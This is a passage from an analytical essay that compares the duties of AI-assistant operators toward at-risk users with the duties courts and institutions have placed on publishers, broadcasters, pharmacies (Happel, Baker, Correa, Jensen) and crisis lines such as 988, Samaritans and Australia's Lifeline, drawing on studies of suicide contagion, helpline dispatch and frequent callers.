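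But protecting vulnerable users would still burden others. Most of the models that Peart and colleagues tested missed signs of distress scattered through a conversation. An operator that made its assistant more sensitive to those signs would also interrupt novelists, nurses and students who had good reasons to discuss suicide. They too have an interest in getting an answer, and a cautious operator might decide that refusing the whole subject was safest, which would be close to the self-censorship Croskey feared.

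### Studies of what happens after publication

A book or song may affect people even when a court declines to hold its publisher or musician liable. Researchers have looked for such effects after the release of one book and one song, and the results point in opposite directions.

In March 1991, the Hemlock Society, a group that advocated voluntary euthanasia, published Derek Humphry's *Final Exit*, a book for terminally ill people that recommended ways to end one's life. Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993 that suicides in New York City by one of the recommended methods rose substantially in the year after publication. Suicides by other methods and the city's overall suicide rate did not change significantly.

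A national study in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* (1994) compared 1991 with 1990 and found much the same. Deaths by one recommended method rose 31%, from 334 to 437, and deaths by another rose 5%, from 3,143 to 3,314. The total number of suicides nationwide did not change.

The book may have influenced how some people died without increasing how many did, but the figures can't establish this. The two increases total 274 deaths in a country with about 30,000 suicides a year. Even if all 274 people would otherwise have lived, an ordinary fall in other suicides could have hidden the difference. The figures also don't prove that the book caused the increases, because comparing one year with the next can't separate its influence from anything else that changed. In the same period, for example, Jack Kevorkian, a doctor who campaigned for assisted suicide, was receiving a great deal of publicity.

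In April 2017, the American rapper Logic released a song whose title was the phone number of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, then the main US crisis line. In it, a caller tells a counsellor that he doesn't want to live any more, and eventually recovers. Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021), writing in the *BMJ*, used daily figures from 2010 onwards to predict how many calls and suicides there would have been without the song. They compared these predictions with the actual numbers on the 34 days when public attention to the song was strongest, judging by the number of tweets about it. Those days followed the song's release and Logic's performances at the MTV Video Music Awards and the Grammys.

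| Over the 34 days | Difference from prediction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the Lifeline | 9,915 more (6.9%) | 6,594 to 13,236 more |
| Suicides | 245 fewer (5.5%) | 36 to 453 fewer |

This works out at roughly 290 extra calls and seven fewer suicides a day. The evidence for the rise in calls is much stronger than the evidence for the fall in suicides. Calls rose significantly after each of the three events, most of all after the MTV awards, which also brought the longest period of attention. Suicides did not fall significantly after any single event, and the result became significant only when the researchers combined all three. They had planned that analysis in advance, which makes a lucky choice of dates less likely. But when they added two smaller peaks in attention, the association with suicides was no longer significant, while the one with calls remained.

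The researchers adjusted for several celebrity deaths and for *13 Reasons Why*, a Netflix drama about a suicide that came out four weeks before the song. They could not tell whether the callers had heard the song, or whether the extra calls were related to the fall in suicides. Three of them had recently worked for the organisation that runs the Lifeline, which is a reason to want an independent replication, though it doesn't invalidate the results. SPRC's *Association of the Song "1-800-273-8255" with Lifeline Calls and Suicides* calls the study well designed but concludes that it does not establish causation.

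None of these studies could justify holding an author or a musician liable for a particular death. But together they make it reasonable for anyone who addresses a large audience to leave out methods and include a way to get help, since this takes little effort and the possible benefit is large.

### What broadcasters already do

Many broadcasters work on this basis without a court order. They show a helpline number after a programme that deals with suicide, and often warn viewers before it starts. News organisations also have guidelines for reporting suicides, including a 2017 set from the World Health Organization (mentioned in National Elf Service's *Can hip-hop music help to prevent suicide?*). These are meant to discourage coverage that might lead to imitation and encourage stories about people who got through a crisis. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier research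 in which suicides rose by 13% after news reports of a celebrity's suicide.

The best-known test of such guidelines took place in Vienna. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention asked the media to stop or reduce their coverage of one type of suicide, which had been increasing since 1984. A scoping review of prevention research covers two studies of what followed. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck (1998) counted 19 deaths and attempts of this type in the first half of 1987 and three in the second. Sonneck and colleagues (1994) reported a 75% fall that lasted five years. However, the 1994 study found no significant link between clusters of suicides and media reports, which counts against the theory that the coverage had been causing them. The review describes the evidence as good but not conclusive.

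Voluntary guidelines work only if people follow them, and critics said that *13 Reasons Why* ignored those for portraying suicide safely. Earlier research linked the programme's release to an increase in suicides among Americans aged 10 to 19. More than 870,000 people tweeted about it in three months, over 15 times as many as tweeted about Logic's song in more than a year.

Even a careful broadcaster shows every viewer the same helpline number at the same moment, usually as the credits roll, and never finds out who needed it. Someone who is fine that evening and desperate a week later has to remember the number. An assistant can give it during the conversation in which the user becomes desperate, partly because the assistant is available at that hour and partly because the user has told it something that shows they need help.

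### Separating availability from interaction

| | Usable at any hour | Prompts or replies live | Receives signs of danger | Maker can change what comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom guide | Yes | No | No | Only in a new edition |
| Osbourne's records | Yes | No | No | Only in new recordings |
| KHJ's contest | No | Yes | Some, since Steele could see cars following | Yes |
| Assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the user reveals them | Yes |

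The contest was the least available of the three older examples, yet KHJ's owner was the only defendant to lose. John McCollum could play his records all night, and did play them repeatedly, but Croskey gave this no weight in deciding whether Osbourne owed him anything. KHJ was liable because it was speaking to people as they acted, had reason to know what they were doing, and could still change what it said, all of which are features of interaction in a broad sense.

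An assistant has more of these features than KHJ had. The station addressed all its listeners at once and, at most, saw the two teenagers' cars in a mirror. Sims, in *Tort Liability for Physical Injuries Allegedly Resulting from Media Speech*, sorts such lawsuits into cases of instruction, exhortation and inspiration. The mushroom guide instructed its readers, KHJ exhorted its listeners, and Osbourne's songs at most inspired a mood. An assistant could do all three for one person in one evening, adjusting each reply to that person's last message.

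If a caller to a radio phone-in tells the host that he is thinking of suicide, most people would expect the host to respond with care and a producer to stay on the line with him after the show moves on, even if the show airs for only two hours a week. A relaxation tape that anyone can play at 4 a.m. creates no such expectation, because nobody at the tape company hears the person playing it. An assistant available for only two hours a week would be in much the same position as the phone-in, and its operator would owe the same care over each reply.

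Availability makes that care harder to provide. A phone-in needs one producer for two hours, and KHJ needed someone to watch one red car. An assistant's operator has to watch over far more conversations, at every hour of the night, than people could follow, so it has to rely mostly on software to notice what a producer would hear in a caller's voice.

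## The pharmacist: when knowledge of one customer creates a duty to warn

Since at least the early 1990s, pharmacies have relied on software that compares each new prescription with the customer's allergies and other medicines and alerts the pharmacist if they conflict. American courts have had to decide what a pharmacy owes a customer once it has this information. An operator is in a similar position when a user tells its assistant about an illness.

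### Why the doctor usually does the warning

In most US states that have considered the question, a pharmacist who correctly fills a valid prescription has no duty to warn the customer about the drug's general side effects. This follows from the learned intermediary doctrine. Companies that sell unavoidably dangerous products normally have to warn users, but the maker of a prescription drug only has to warn the doctor, the "learned intermediary" who decides what each patient needs to know. Many courts have extended this exception to pharmacies.

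In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy*, Justice Cowin (2002) adopted the rule for Massachusetts and collected other courts' reasons for it. The doctor knows the patient's history and has already weighed the drug's risks against its benefits. A pharmacy that feared lawsuits might also warn customers about every side effect, however minor or unproven, and scare some out of taking medicine they need.

A crisis message shown to every user has the same drawback, but a warning to one person about a danger specific to them does not. Cowin therefore limited the rule to pharmacists who don't know that a drug is unusually dangerous for the customer.

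### Heidi Happel's allergies

Heidi Happel had used a Wal-Mart pharmacy in Illinois about six times. On every visit the staff asked about allergies, and she told them she was allergic to aspirin, ibuprofen and acetaminophen (paracetamol). In August 1993 her doctor phoned in a prescription for Toradol, a painkiller that people with an aspirin allergy should not take. He knew about her allergies but not about this danger. The pharmacist who took his call knew that the drug was unsafe for people with such allergies, and Happel's allergies were in the computer. According to the pharmacy's manager, anyone filling the prescription would have had to override an alert.

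Happel's chest felt tight within 40 minutes of her first dose. She phoned the pharmacy, where someone told her the drug shouldn't be causing a reaction. Doctors at the hospital found that she was in anaphylactic shock, a severe allergic reaction.

In Happel v. Wal-Mart (2002), Wal-Mart argued that warning a customer about her drug allergy was the doctor's job. The Supreme Court of Illinois disagreed. It considered how foreseeable and likely the injury was, the burden of preventing it, and the consequences of imposing a duty. Because Wal-Mart knew about both the allergies and the drug, the injury was easy to foresee and quite likely. Preventing it would have taken a phone call to the doctor or a word to the customer, and the pharmacist already made such calls once or twice a month. The court therefore recognised what it called a narrow duty. A pharmacy that has information about a patient's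 allergies, and knows that a drug is contraindicated for that patient, must warn either the patient or the doctor.

Wal-Mart also predicted that pharmacies would avoid the duty by no longer asking about allergies, which is the incentive Jai Dhyani later complained of. The court replied that customers who answer the question rely on the pharmacy to act on what they say, and that a pharmacy could have no other reason for asking. A pharmacy that chose to collect the information therefore had to use it. The case went back for trial, and a jury awarded Happel and her husband $465,400, as Judge Williams noted in *Happel v. Walmart Stores, Inc* (2010).

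### Cheap warnings that pharmacies did not owe

The small burden of warning helped Happel's case, but a later Illinois case suggests it would not have been enough without the pharmacy's specific knowledge. Stephan Urbaniak took Reglan, a drug for a stomach disorder, for six years. An official warning advised against taking it for more than 12 weeks in most cases because it can cause a movement disorder that is often irreversible. Urbaniak developed the disorder, and his doctor admitted he hadn't known about the risk. The pharmacy had given Urbaniak a leaflet containing the warning, but he never read it. He argued that a pharmacist should have told him aloud or contacted the doctor.

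An Illinois appeals court rejected the claim in 2019, according to IADC's *Andrew Kopon Jr. Obtains Win in Illinois First District Appellate Court*, a notice from an association of defence lawyers. The pharmacy had no reason to think that Reglan was more dangerous for Urbaniak than for anyone else, and some doctors prescribed it for much longer than 12 weeks. Calling the doctor would have been no harder than making the call Wal-Mart failed to make, but to object, a pharmacist would have had to question the doctor's medical judgement. Happel's case required no such judgement because the drug was simply wrong for her.

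HarrisMartin's *Pharmacies Not Liable for Failure to Warn Patient of Excessive Quantities* (2016) describes an Illinois case against two pharmacies whose customer died after receiving allegedly excessive prescriptions. Both had access to his prescription history, but the court held that Illinois law did not require them to monitor it for unusually large or frequent prescriptions.

A pharmacy is in a weaker position when its own system has already flagged the risk. *Jensen v. Walgreen Co* (Justice Petersen, 2025) concerned Steven Jensen, who had taken an opioid painkiller for years when his doctor added a sedative. Walgreens had a record of both drugs, and its pharmacist overrode an on-screen alert about the combination without calling the doctor. Jensen died from the drugs' combined effects within 36 hours. The Utah Supreme Court unanimously allowed his family's claim to continue, holding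 that the learned intermediary doctrine covers a drug's general risks but not a known risk to a specific patient. Petersen found that most state courts that had considered the issue had limited the doctrine in negligence cases.

Petersen also stressed that a duty alone does not make a pharmacy liable. The family still had to prove carelessness and causation. Jensen's doctor testified that he would have told the pharmacist to fill the prescription anyway. But Jensen had been worried about side effects, and there was evidence that he would have refused the drug if the pharmacist had warned him. She left that dispute for trial.

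### Assumed duty and the advertised computer

A pharmacy can also take on a duty that the law would not otherwise impose. Many courts follow section 323 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that legal scholars prepared and that binds a state's courts only where they adopt it. Section 323 applies to anyone who undertakes, for payment or for free, to provide a service that they should recognise as necessary for another person's protection. If they fail to take reasonable care, they are liable for the physical harm that results, provided that:

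- the failure increased the risk of that harm, or
- the harm occurred because the other person relied on the service.

*Baker v. Arbor Drugs, Inc* (Jansen, 1996) applied the same idea in Michigan without citing the section. Robert Baker took an antidepressant his doctor had prescribed after a suicide attempt. He knew it could be dangerous with certain other medicines and was careful about what he took. When he caught a cold, another doctor prescribed a decongestant that was unsafe to take with the antidepressant. Baker took the prescription to the Arbor Drugs store that had supplied his antidepressant eleven days earlier. The store's computer detected the conflict, but a technician probably overrode the alert, and the pharmacist said she never saw it. Baker had a stroke that evening. He died by suicide about five months later, leaving a note that gave the stroke as one of his reasons.

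Arbor had advertised the computer widely. One commercial said it gave pharmacists a customer's full medication history, "so we're aware of any possible medication interactions". Jansen held that Arbor had assumed a duty to operate the system with due care when it used the system and then advertised that it would catch harmful combinations. She also allowed claims for fraud and for violations of Michigan's consumer protection law. A supervisor had testified that the system was very new and the company was still testing it, so a jury could find that Arbor had made its promise recklessly.

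Courts try not to turn a small act of help into a large duty. Cowin discusses an Illinois pharmacist who put a drowsiness label on a bottle of painkillers but left off a warning about alcohol, though the computer had suggested both. The pharmacist later explained that the alcohol label offended customers because it seemed to imply that they drank. The patient died, allegedly after combining the drug with alcohol. The Illinois court held in 1992 that the pharmacy had undertaken only to warn of drowsiness, and had done so accurately. Pharmacies would stop using labels if one label created a duty to list every danger.

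The form that CVS gave Robert Cottam went further, listing several side effects of his antidepressant but omitting a rare one that needs urgent treatment. When he developed it, he waited about thirty hours before getting help, and suffered a permanent injury. A jury divided the blame almost equally and awarded him $357,000. Cowin upheld the award, explaining that a patient could reasonably have taken the form for a complete list. She reasoned that the scope of a duty that a pharmacy takes on depends on everything it has communicated, including its advertising, and on what the patient could reasonably believe it had promised. CVS had failed to raise the issue properly at trial, so Cowin didn't need this reasoning to decide the case, but she set it out to guide later ones.

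### How far the duty goes

Yarushka Rivera had epilepsy and needed a drug to control her seizures. When she turned 19, her insurer would no longer pay for it unless her neurologist completed a form, which took ten minutes at most. The insurer told only the pharmacy about this requirement. Walgreens staff could fax the neurologist with one click. Rivera's mother said pharmacists repeatedly promised to contact him, which Walgreens disputed. His office denied ever hearing from the pharmacy. Rivera couldn't afford the $399.99 price. She died after a seizure in October 2009, having gone without the drug for much of the previous three months.

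A majority of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held in *Correa v. Schoeck* (2018) that Walgreens had to take reasonable steps to notify both Rivera and her neurologist each time she tried to fill the prescription. They based this duty on the pharmacist's role in patient care, Walgreens' knowledge of the missing form, usual industry practice and the foreseeable danger of going without the drug. Telling Rivera alone would not have been enough, partly because a doctor's office might dismiss a patient's request as unnecessary anxiety. But Walgreens did not have to confirm that the neurologist had received the message or keep calling until he acted.

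In dissent, Justice Lowy agreed that pharmacists should tell the patient, but disagreed that they had a legal duty to contact the doctor. Walgreens could not complete the form or make anyone else complete it. He worried that patients would feel falsely secure and stop pressing their doctors, and asked whether the pharmacies that tried hardest would face the most liability.

His first worry carries some weight for assistants, because a user who believes the assistant is watching for signs of danger may be slower to tell a friend. The majority's limits on the duty partly answer his second worry, since a pharmacy can protect itself by sending a notice and keeping a record of it. With similarly little effort, an operator could give a clear warning whenever a known danger comes up, without having to guarantee the outcome.

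### What an assistant knows about a user

Suppose a man tells an assistant in March that he takes the same antidepressant as Robert Baker and that he once attempted suicide, and the assistant stores both facts. In June he catches a cold and asks what to buy, and the assistant recommends the decongestant that Baker took. This is very close to Happel's case because the operator's system holds the relevant fact about this user, the danger is well established, and a warning would take one sentence.

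The suicide attempt is harder to handle because there is no list of what to avoid saying to someone who has survived one. If the man asks for help with a job application, he might reasonably resent a crisis line's number at the end of the reply. If he writes that he feels as he did before the attempt, the assistant should respond more urgently than it would to a user with no such history. Most cases between these two call for the kind of judgement that the Illinois court would not require from Urbaniak's pharmacist. None of the pharmacy decisions rests on a customer's past suicide attempt. Baker had made one, but Jansen based the duty on Arbor's computer and its advertising.

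An operator might not be able to defend itself by saying that no employee had read the March conversation. Baker's pharmacist said that she hadn't seen the alert, and the claim against Arbor went ahead anyway. If the assistant uses a stored fact to personalise its replies in June, the operator can hardly claim that the fact was unavailable when it mattered for the man's safety. But if he has switched memory off and the March conversation exists only in an archive, the Illinois case about prescription histories suggests that the operator would not have to search for it. Raine v. OpenAI also involves a dispute over what an operator knew about a user's danger.

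Operators could avoid some of this knowledge by storing less, as Wal-Mart predicted pharmacies would. The Illinois court's reply doesn't fit assistants as well, because an assistant may store a user's illness for reasons unrelated to safety, such as sparing the user from explaining it again. Someone who mentions depression while drafting an email to his manager may not expect the assistant to look out for him afterwards. Storing less also protects privacy, which is one attraction of limits on stored memory for children, such as those in Adam's Law. But a system can't act on a disclosure it no longer holds.

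The operator's position would be clearer if it advertised that its assistant recognises signs of crisis and directs people to help. Baker would then support a duty to run that safeguard with reasonable care. Launching it before testing was complete, or letting it fail in long conversations without telling anyone, could breach the duty. Displaying a crisis line's number at the bottom of the screen is a much smaller promise, more like the drowsiness label. Under Cowin's approach, a notice that the assistant is not a medical service would also count, though it might not undo the impression left by months of advertising. The user would still have to show that the failure increased the danger or that he had relied on the safeguard, and reliance would be hard to show if he had never heard of it.

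### Where the comparison with pharmacists is weak

An assistant can't verify what users type, and users write fiction, ask questions for friends and sometimes lie. But pharmacies also depend on what customers tell them, and Wal-Mart knew about Happel's allergies because she had reported them. The possibility of error matters more when the response is more intrusive. An unnecessary warning about a decongestant does little harm, but contacting a novelist's relative about a fictional character could do a lot of harm. Unverified information is therefore enough to justify a warning or a question, but it is a poor basis for drastic action.

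There is also no doctor between the operator and the user, which removes the operator's best defence. The learned intermediary doctrine excuses a pharmacy only on the assumption that someone better informed will give the warning, and a man who asks an assistant about a cold remedy may never ask anyone else. But the doctor's presence also limited what the pharmacist had to do. Wal-Mart could have met its duty by calling the doctor, who would then have chosen another drug. An operator has nobody to call, so it must either give only a warning or exercise the medical judgement that courts have tried to keep away from pharmacists.

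The most serious difference may be that assistants have no licence. Massachusetts law already required pharmacists to review new prescriptions for dangers and offer patients advice, and the court in Correa drew on those rules and on professional custom. Petersen's standard is that a pharmacist must act as a reasonably prudent pharmacist would. Assistants have no equivalent profession, although *Acting with AI* proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard as a similar benchmark. Without a professional role, an operator that merely failed to help could compare itself to the pastors in Nally, who had no duty to refer a suicidal man even though they may have known of the danger.

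That comparison works less well when the assistant supplies the harmful advice. Wal-Mart, Arbor and the pharmacist who served Jensen each handed over a drug that hurt the customer, and recommending a dangerous decongestant is a similar act. The operator's case is stronger if a user mentions a past suicide attempt and the assistant says nothing about it. Correa shows that a court can impose a duty even when the pharmacy supplied nothing, but the court relied heavily on what pharmacists are trained and expected to do.

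### Does a 24-hour pharmacy owe more?

None of the Illinois, Michigan, Massachusetts and Utah opinions treats a pharmacy's opening hours as a reason to impose or strengthen a duty. Jansen lists the considerations that Michigan courts use, including foreseeability, the relationship between the parties and the burden of taking care, but not opening hours. A pharmacy that knows about a customer's allergy owes the same warning whether it is open for eight hours a day or never closes.

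The time of day can still affect what a pharmacist has to do to meet the duty. Petersen leaves those details to the standard of care, meaning what a reasonable pharmacist would do in the circumstances. If a customer brings in a dangerous prescription at noon, a quick call to the doctor might be enough. At 3 a.m. the doctor's office is probably shut, so a reasonable pharmacist might explain the danger to the customer directly and hold the drug back until someone can reach the doctor. The customer is also less able to get a second opinion at that hour, so the warning has to be clear enough to act on without one.

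A pharmacy chain that advertises "open 24 hours" promises only that customers can get in. If it also advertised that a pharmacist would check every prescription for dangerous combinations all night, Baker would support holding it to that promise at 3 a.m., even if only one tired employee was working.

Longer hours also mean the duty can apply more often. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that Walgreens had to give notice each time Rivera tried to fill her prescription, but her family could make only a limited number of trips to the store. Someone can return to an assistant twenty times in one night, and if the operator repeated the same warning each time, the user would probably learn to ignore it.

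## Crisis lines: what services that answer at any hour owe their callers

Crisis lines are the human service that most resembles an always-available assistant. After decades of running them, organisations still disagree about what they owe a caller who refuses help and what to do about callers who ring every day.

The main American line is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the successor to the service in Logic's song. It links more than 200 independent local centres, which the nonprofit Vibrant Emotional Health coordinates with federal money. It adopted its three-digit number in July 2022 and has since received 23.3 million calls, texts and chats, according to the health policy group KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026).

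### How a 988 call proceeds

Every centre must follow 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024). The counsellor builds some rapport and then, ideally within about five minutes (or five to seven messages in a text chat), asks whether the caller has had any thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Counsellors can change the wording, but they have to ask everyone. The accompanying guide, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, explains that contacting a service whose mission is suicide prevention is reason enough to ask.

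That reason doesn't apply to assistants, which people mostly open for other purposes. Few users would want to answer a question about suicide before getting help with a spreadsheet. 988 can treat a call alone as a sign of possible danger, but an assistant's operator has to wait for a sign in the conversation.

If the caller answers yes to the second question, an attempt may be under way, and the counsellor must find out before going any further. A yes to the first leads to a fuller assessment of the caller's desire to die, their intent, their capability of acting on it, and "buffers" such as friends or plans for the future. Suicidal desire is fairly common and doesn't put someone at imminent risk by itself. The risk is imminent if the counsellor believes that, without urgent action, the caller is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future.

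The counsellor also listens to the caller's story and works out a safety plan with them. Ideally, this is a written list of warning signs, ways of coping, distractions, people and professionals to contact, and steps to make the caller's surroundings safer. The counsellor ends the call by offering follow-up if the caller needs it. 988 Lifeline's *Research and Evaluation* cites a 2015 review in which 122 of 134 centres provided some kind of follow-up.

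If the risk is imminent, the counsellor must look for the least invasive step that would keep the caller safe. A relative might stay the night, or a mobile crisis team might visit. Emergency services are the last resort, for when the caller can't or won't do anything to stay safe, or has already begun an attempt. The counsellor must then ask for help to be sent, with or without the caller's consent, and the centre must check that the responders reached the person. A supervisor reviews the decision, ideally within 72 hours, and considers whether something less invasive would have worked.

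Only one requirement in the policy depends on opening hours. Counsellors must be able to consult a supervisor whenever their centre is operating, so a centre that stays open all night needs a supervisor on duty all night. The centre's duties to each caller are the same at any hour.

### When a caller refuses help

Sending an ambulance or the police to someone who has refused them is paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice for their own good. Philosophers call it soft if the choice is not fully voluntary and hard if it is. 988 Lifeline's *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (2024) gives a soft paternalist defence. It says that people are typically ambivalent about dying until the very end, and that ringing a suicide prevention service is itself a sign of ambivalence. Severe distress can also narrow a person's thinking until they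 can't see alternatives, and psychosis, alcohol or drugs may impair their judgement further.

The argument from ambivalence is weaker than it seems. A caller may be unsure about dying but certain that she doesn't want police at her door, and she may have rung a helpline because she expected only to talk. The evidence about impaired thinking is a better reason to override her refusal, but it applies to some callers much more than others.

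The same document describes the harm that dispatch can do. Police are armed, and their encounters with people in mental distress sometimes end in injury or death. Discrimination makes these encounters worse for Black and Indigenous people, other people of colour, and disabled and LGBTQ people. A police visit can out a gay teenager to their parents. The caller may get a bill for the ambulance and the hospital, which is especially hard on someone whose crisis was partly about money. Some people feel so ashamed or frightened afterwards that they never ask for help again.

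Trans Lifeline, a peer support line run by and for transgender people, rejects any dispatch of emergency responders without the caller's consent. Its report *The Problem With 988* (2024) argues that 988 has made such interventions systematic, which harms callers' safety, privacy and autonomy, and that they lead to police involvement and psychiatric hospitalization. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that the 2022 rewrite of 988's policy dropped the term "active rescue" but worked much like the old one.

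Fear of dispatch may also keep people from calling. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) reports a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults in which 41% worried that 988 would send law enforcement and 40% worried that they would be forced to go to hospital. If those fears deter callers or lead them to understate their danger, a dispatch policy that saves some people could also contribute to deaths that counsellors never learn about.

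Samaritans, which serves the UK and Ireland, gives more weight to the caller's self-determination than 988 does. It believes that people should make their own decisions wherever possible, because telling them what to do takes responsibility away from them. The privacy statement of one London branch says that volunteers may call an ambulance if they are concerned that a caller can't decide for themselves. Samaritans' *Privacy statement* adds that the charity may have to share information with the police or other services when a child or vulnerable adult is at risk.

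Suppose a sober, lucid woman says that she intends to end her life tonight and wants nobody sent. If a 988 counsellor judged the risk imminent and couldn't agree on any plan with her, he would have to send someone anyway. A Samaritans volunteer or someone at Trans Lifeline would probably keep listening. If she then became too confused to follow the conversation, Samaritans might call an ambulance, while Trans Lifeline would still want her agreement. The three services have different rules about when a refusal is binding, and none bases its rule on its opening hours.

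### How often counsellors send help

The most detailed study of these decisions, *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016), uses American data from 2012. For the study, 132 counsellors at eight centres filled in a form after each call from someone they judged to be at imminent risk. In 76.4% of the 491 calls they reported on, the caller agreed to at least one step to stay safe.

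| | All imminent-risk calls (491) | Calls with an attempt in progress (99) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency services, with the caller's agreement | 19.1% | 30.3% |
| Emergency services, without it | 24.6% | 47.5% |
| Risk fell enough that rescue was not needed | 39.1% | 10.1% |

Whether a caller consented seems to have depended partly on who answered. Volunteers took some step without consent, usually sending emergency services, on 42.7% of their calls, compared with 23.7% for paid staff. The two groups may have received different kinds of calls, but counsellors who spent more hours a week on the phones also acted without consent less often. Counsellors did so on 18.2% of calls when the caller engaged well with them, compared with 53.7% when the caller didn't. The forms record only the counsellors' side, and they can't show whether sending an ambulance saved anyone's life.

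One argument for dispatching emergency services comes from calls made before the Lifeline had a firm policy on it. Gould and colleagues describe an earlier project in which researchers listened in on calls, including 33 with a suicide attempt in progress. Counsellors were known to have sent emergency services on six of these calls, and on eight the caller changed their mind. On the other 19, the researchers observed nothing that reduced the danger. The Lifeline wrote its policy partly in response to such findings.

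Emergencies make up a small share of crisis line calls. Drapeau, who directs research at Vibrant, found that centres reporting data for the four fiscal years from 2020 to 2023 sent emergency services on 38,759 of nearly two million calls, or 2%. They did so without the caller's consent on at least 16,402 calls, or 0.8% of the total. If that rate held for the 15.8 million calls to 988 since its launch, counsellors have sent emergency services without consent about 130,000 times. Practice has also varied widely between centres. In a 2007 sample of four, one sent emergency services on 0.5% of its calls and another on 8.5%.

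An operator could remove that kind of variation by giving its assistant the same instructions everywhere. But a bad instruction would then affect every user, whereas a poorly run crisis centre affects only its own callers.

### Does 988 reduce deaths?

People generally feel better after talking to a crisis line. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, covers nine studies of telephone lines in several countries, all of which found less suicidal distress after a call. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025) describes an early American study in which callers rated their hopelessness and intent to die significantly lower at the end of the call than at the start. Since people tend to call when they feel worst, some might have improved without the call.

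The best recent evidence on deaths is an April 2026 study in *JAMA*. Vishal Patel and colleagues at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital used death records from 1999 to mid-2022 to predict how many Americans aged 15 to 34 would die by suicide after the 988 lifeline launched. By the end of 2024, 35,529 had died, 11% fewer than the 39,901 predicted, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *988 lifeline tied to 11% drop in youth suicide deaths*. The gap remained when the researchers left the pandemic years out of their model. Among people aged 65 and over, deaths were only about 4.5% lower than predicted.

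They also compared states. In the ten where 988 calls had increased most, deaths were 18% below the prediction, compared with about 11% in the ten where calls had increased least. This fits with the line saving lives, but because deaths also fell well short of the prediction where few extra people called, something else was probably helping, or the model predicted too many deaths. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher outside the study, told Scientific American (*Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*) that states with higher use may also be investing more in suicide prevention generally. Nationally, suicide deaths at all ages then rose by nearly 250 in 2025 even as more people contacted 988, according to provisional figures in KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026). A rise that small could have many causes, but it is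 a reason not to credit the line with the whole earlier decline.

Calls more than doubled after the switch to 988. Longer hours can't explain anything the new line achieved, because the old one was already open around the clock. The new number was easier to remember, and Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026) notes that a $1.5 billion campaign expanded the centres and their workforce.

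Fewer than one in five people in crisis use the 988 Lifeline, according to Wise (2026) in *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* In Ueda-Ballmer's survey of adults under 50, far more people mentioned generative AI than 988 as a place they might look for mental health support.

### The callers who ring every day

Australia's largest helpline, also called Lifeline, received 884,000 crisis calls in 2014 and answered 83% of them. It knew it could answer more if some people rang less often, so it commissioned researchers to find out who those people were. In *Frequent callers to telephone helplines* (2016), Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues analysed 411,725 calls from an 18-month period. They defined a frequent caller as someone who averaged at least two calls every three days over any period longer than a week. The 2,594 people who met this definition were 3% of callers but made 60% of the calls.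 They made about 95 calls each, while everyone else averaged fewer than two.

Pirkis and colleagues rejected the idea that frequent callers are time-wasters. Suicidality, self-harm and domestic violence were more common among them. In a survey at two centres, 69 people said they had rung at least 20 times in the past month. Asked what had prompted their latest call, they most often said that they regularly rang to let Lifeline know how they were feeling (86%), while 59% said they had nobody else to talk to and 39% said they were in an immediate crisis.

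Many of these callers had professional help. In a separate sample of Australian patients with depressive symptoms, those who often used helplines were also more likely to see psychologists and psychiatrists and to visit emergency departments. That sample included only 16 frequent users, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that helplines added to medical care rather than replacing it. The frequent callers seemed to lack company. Of the 19 who gave longer interviews, 13 lived alone and 15 were unable to work.

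Some of the people interviewed called out of habit and couldn't resist the urge, some wanted support with constant stress, and others rang when a particular event upset them. Unrestricted access to the line was one of several things that kept all of them calling. This is some of the most direct evidence that constant availability can itself encourage heavy use, although it comes from a very small group.

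Helplines have tried limiting how many calls a person can make and how long each can last, or assigning each frequent caller to one counsellor. In their review of research from 1960 to 2012, Pirkis and colleagues found that trials of both approaches showed promise in reducing calls and, to a lesser extent, callers' suicidality. They warned that many of the studies were old, small or unrepresentative. Researchers don't agree on who counts as a frequent caller, which may be why, as *Tracking and Profiling Repeated Users Over Time in Text-Based Counseling* points out, they disagree on whether such callers are at higher risk of suicide.

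Pirkis and colleagues proposed a gentler scheme, in which frequent callers could choose to work with one specially trained counsellor towards agreed goals. The calls would be at set times, perhaps daily at first, then weekly, and eventually monthly. Callers would have to give their names, but could still ring the ordinary line in an acute crisis. The researchers wanted a randomised trial before any wider use, because the scheme might do harm or add to the number of calls.

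Samaritans also limits access for some people who contact it a lot in a short period. In a *Morning Star* article, *The Samaritans*, Hunt describes secret restrictions and automated blocks, and says the charity admits that it doesn't clearly tell frequent callers that it may cut them off, or why. Researchers have rarely asked callers what they think of such limits. The Australian interviews explored why people kept ringing, and Pirkis and colleagues recommended asking frequent callers about the new scheme before testing it.

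### Limits that free the line and limits that help the caller

Pirkis and colleagues gave two reasons for limiting calls. A frequent caller may prevent several other people from getting through, and may develop a dependence on the service that isn't in their own interests. Both reasons support a cap on calls to a helpline, so the helpline doesn't have to choose between them. Only the second can support a cap on an AI assistant, because one user's long conversation doesn't keep anyone else waiting. Some operators do restrict how many messages people can send for free, but users can usually pay to continue. An operator that limits use to protect the user therefore has to justify the limit by its benefit to that user.

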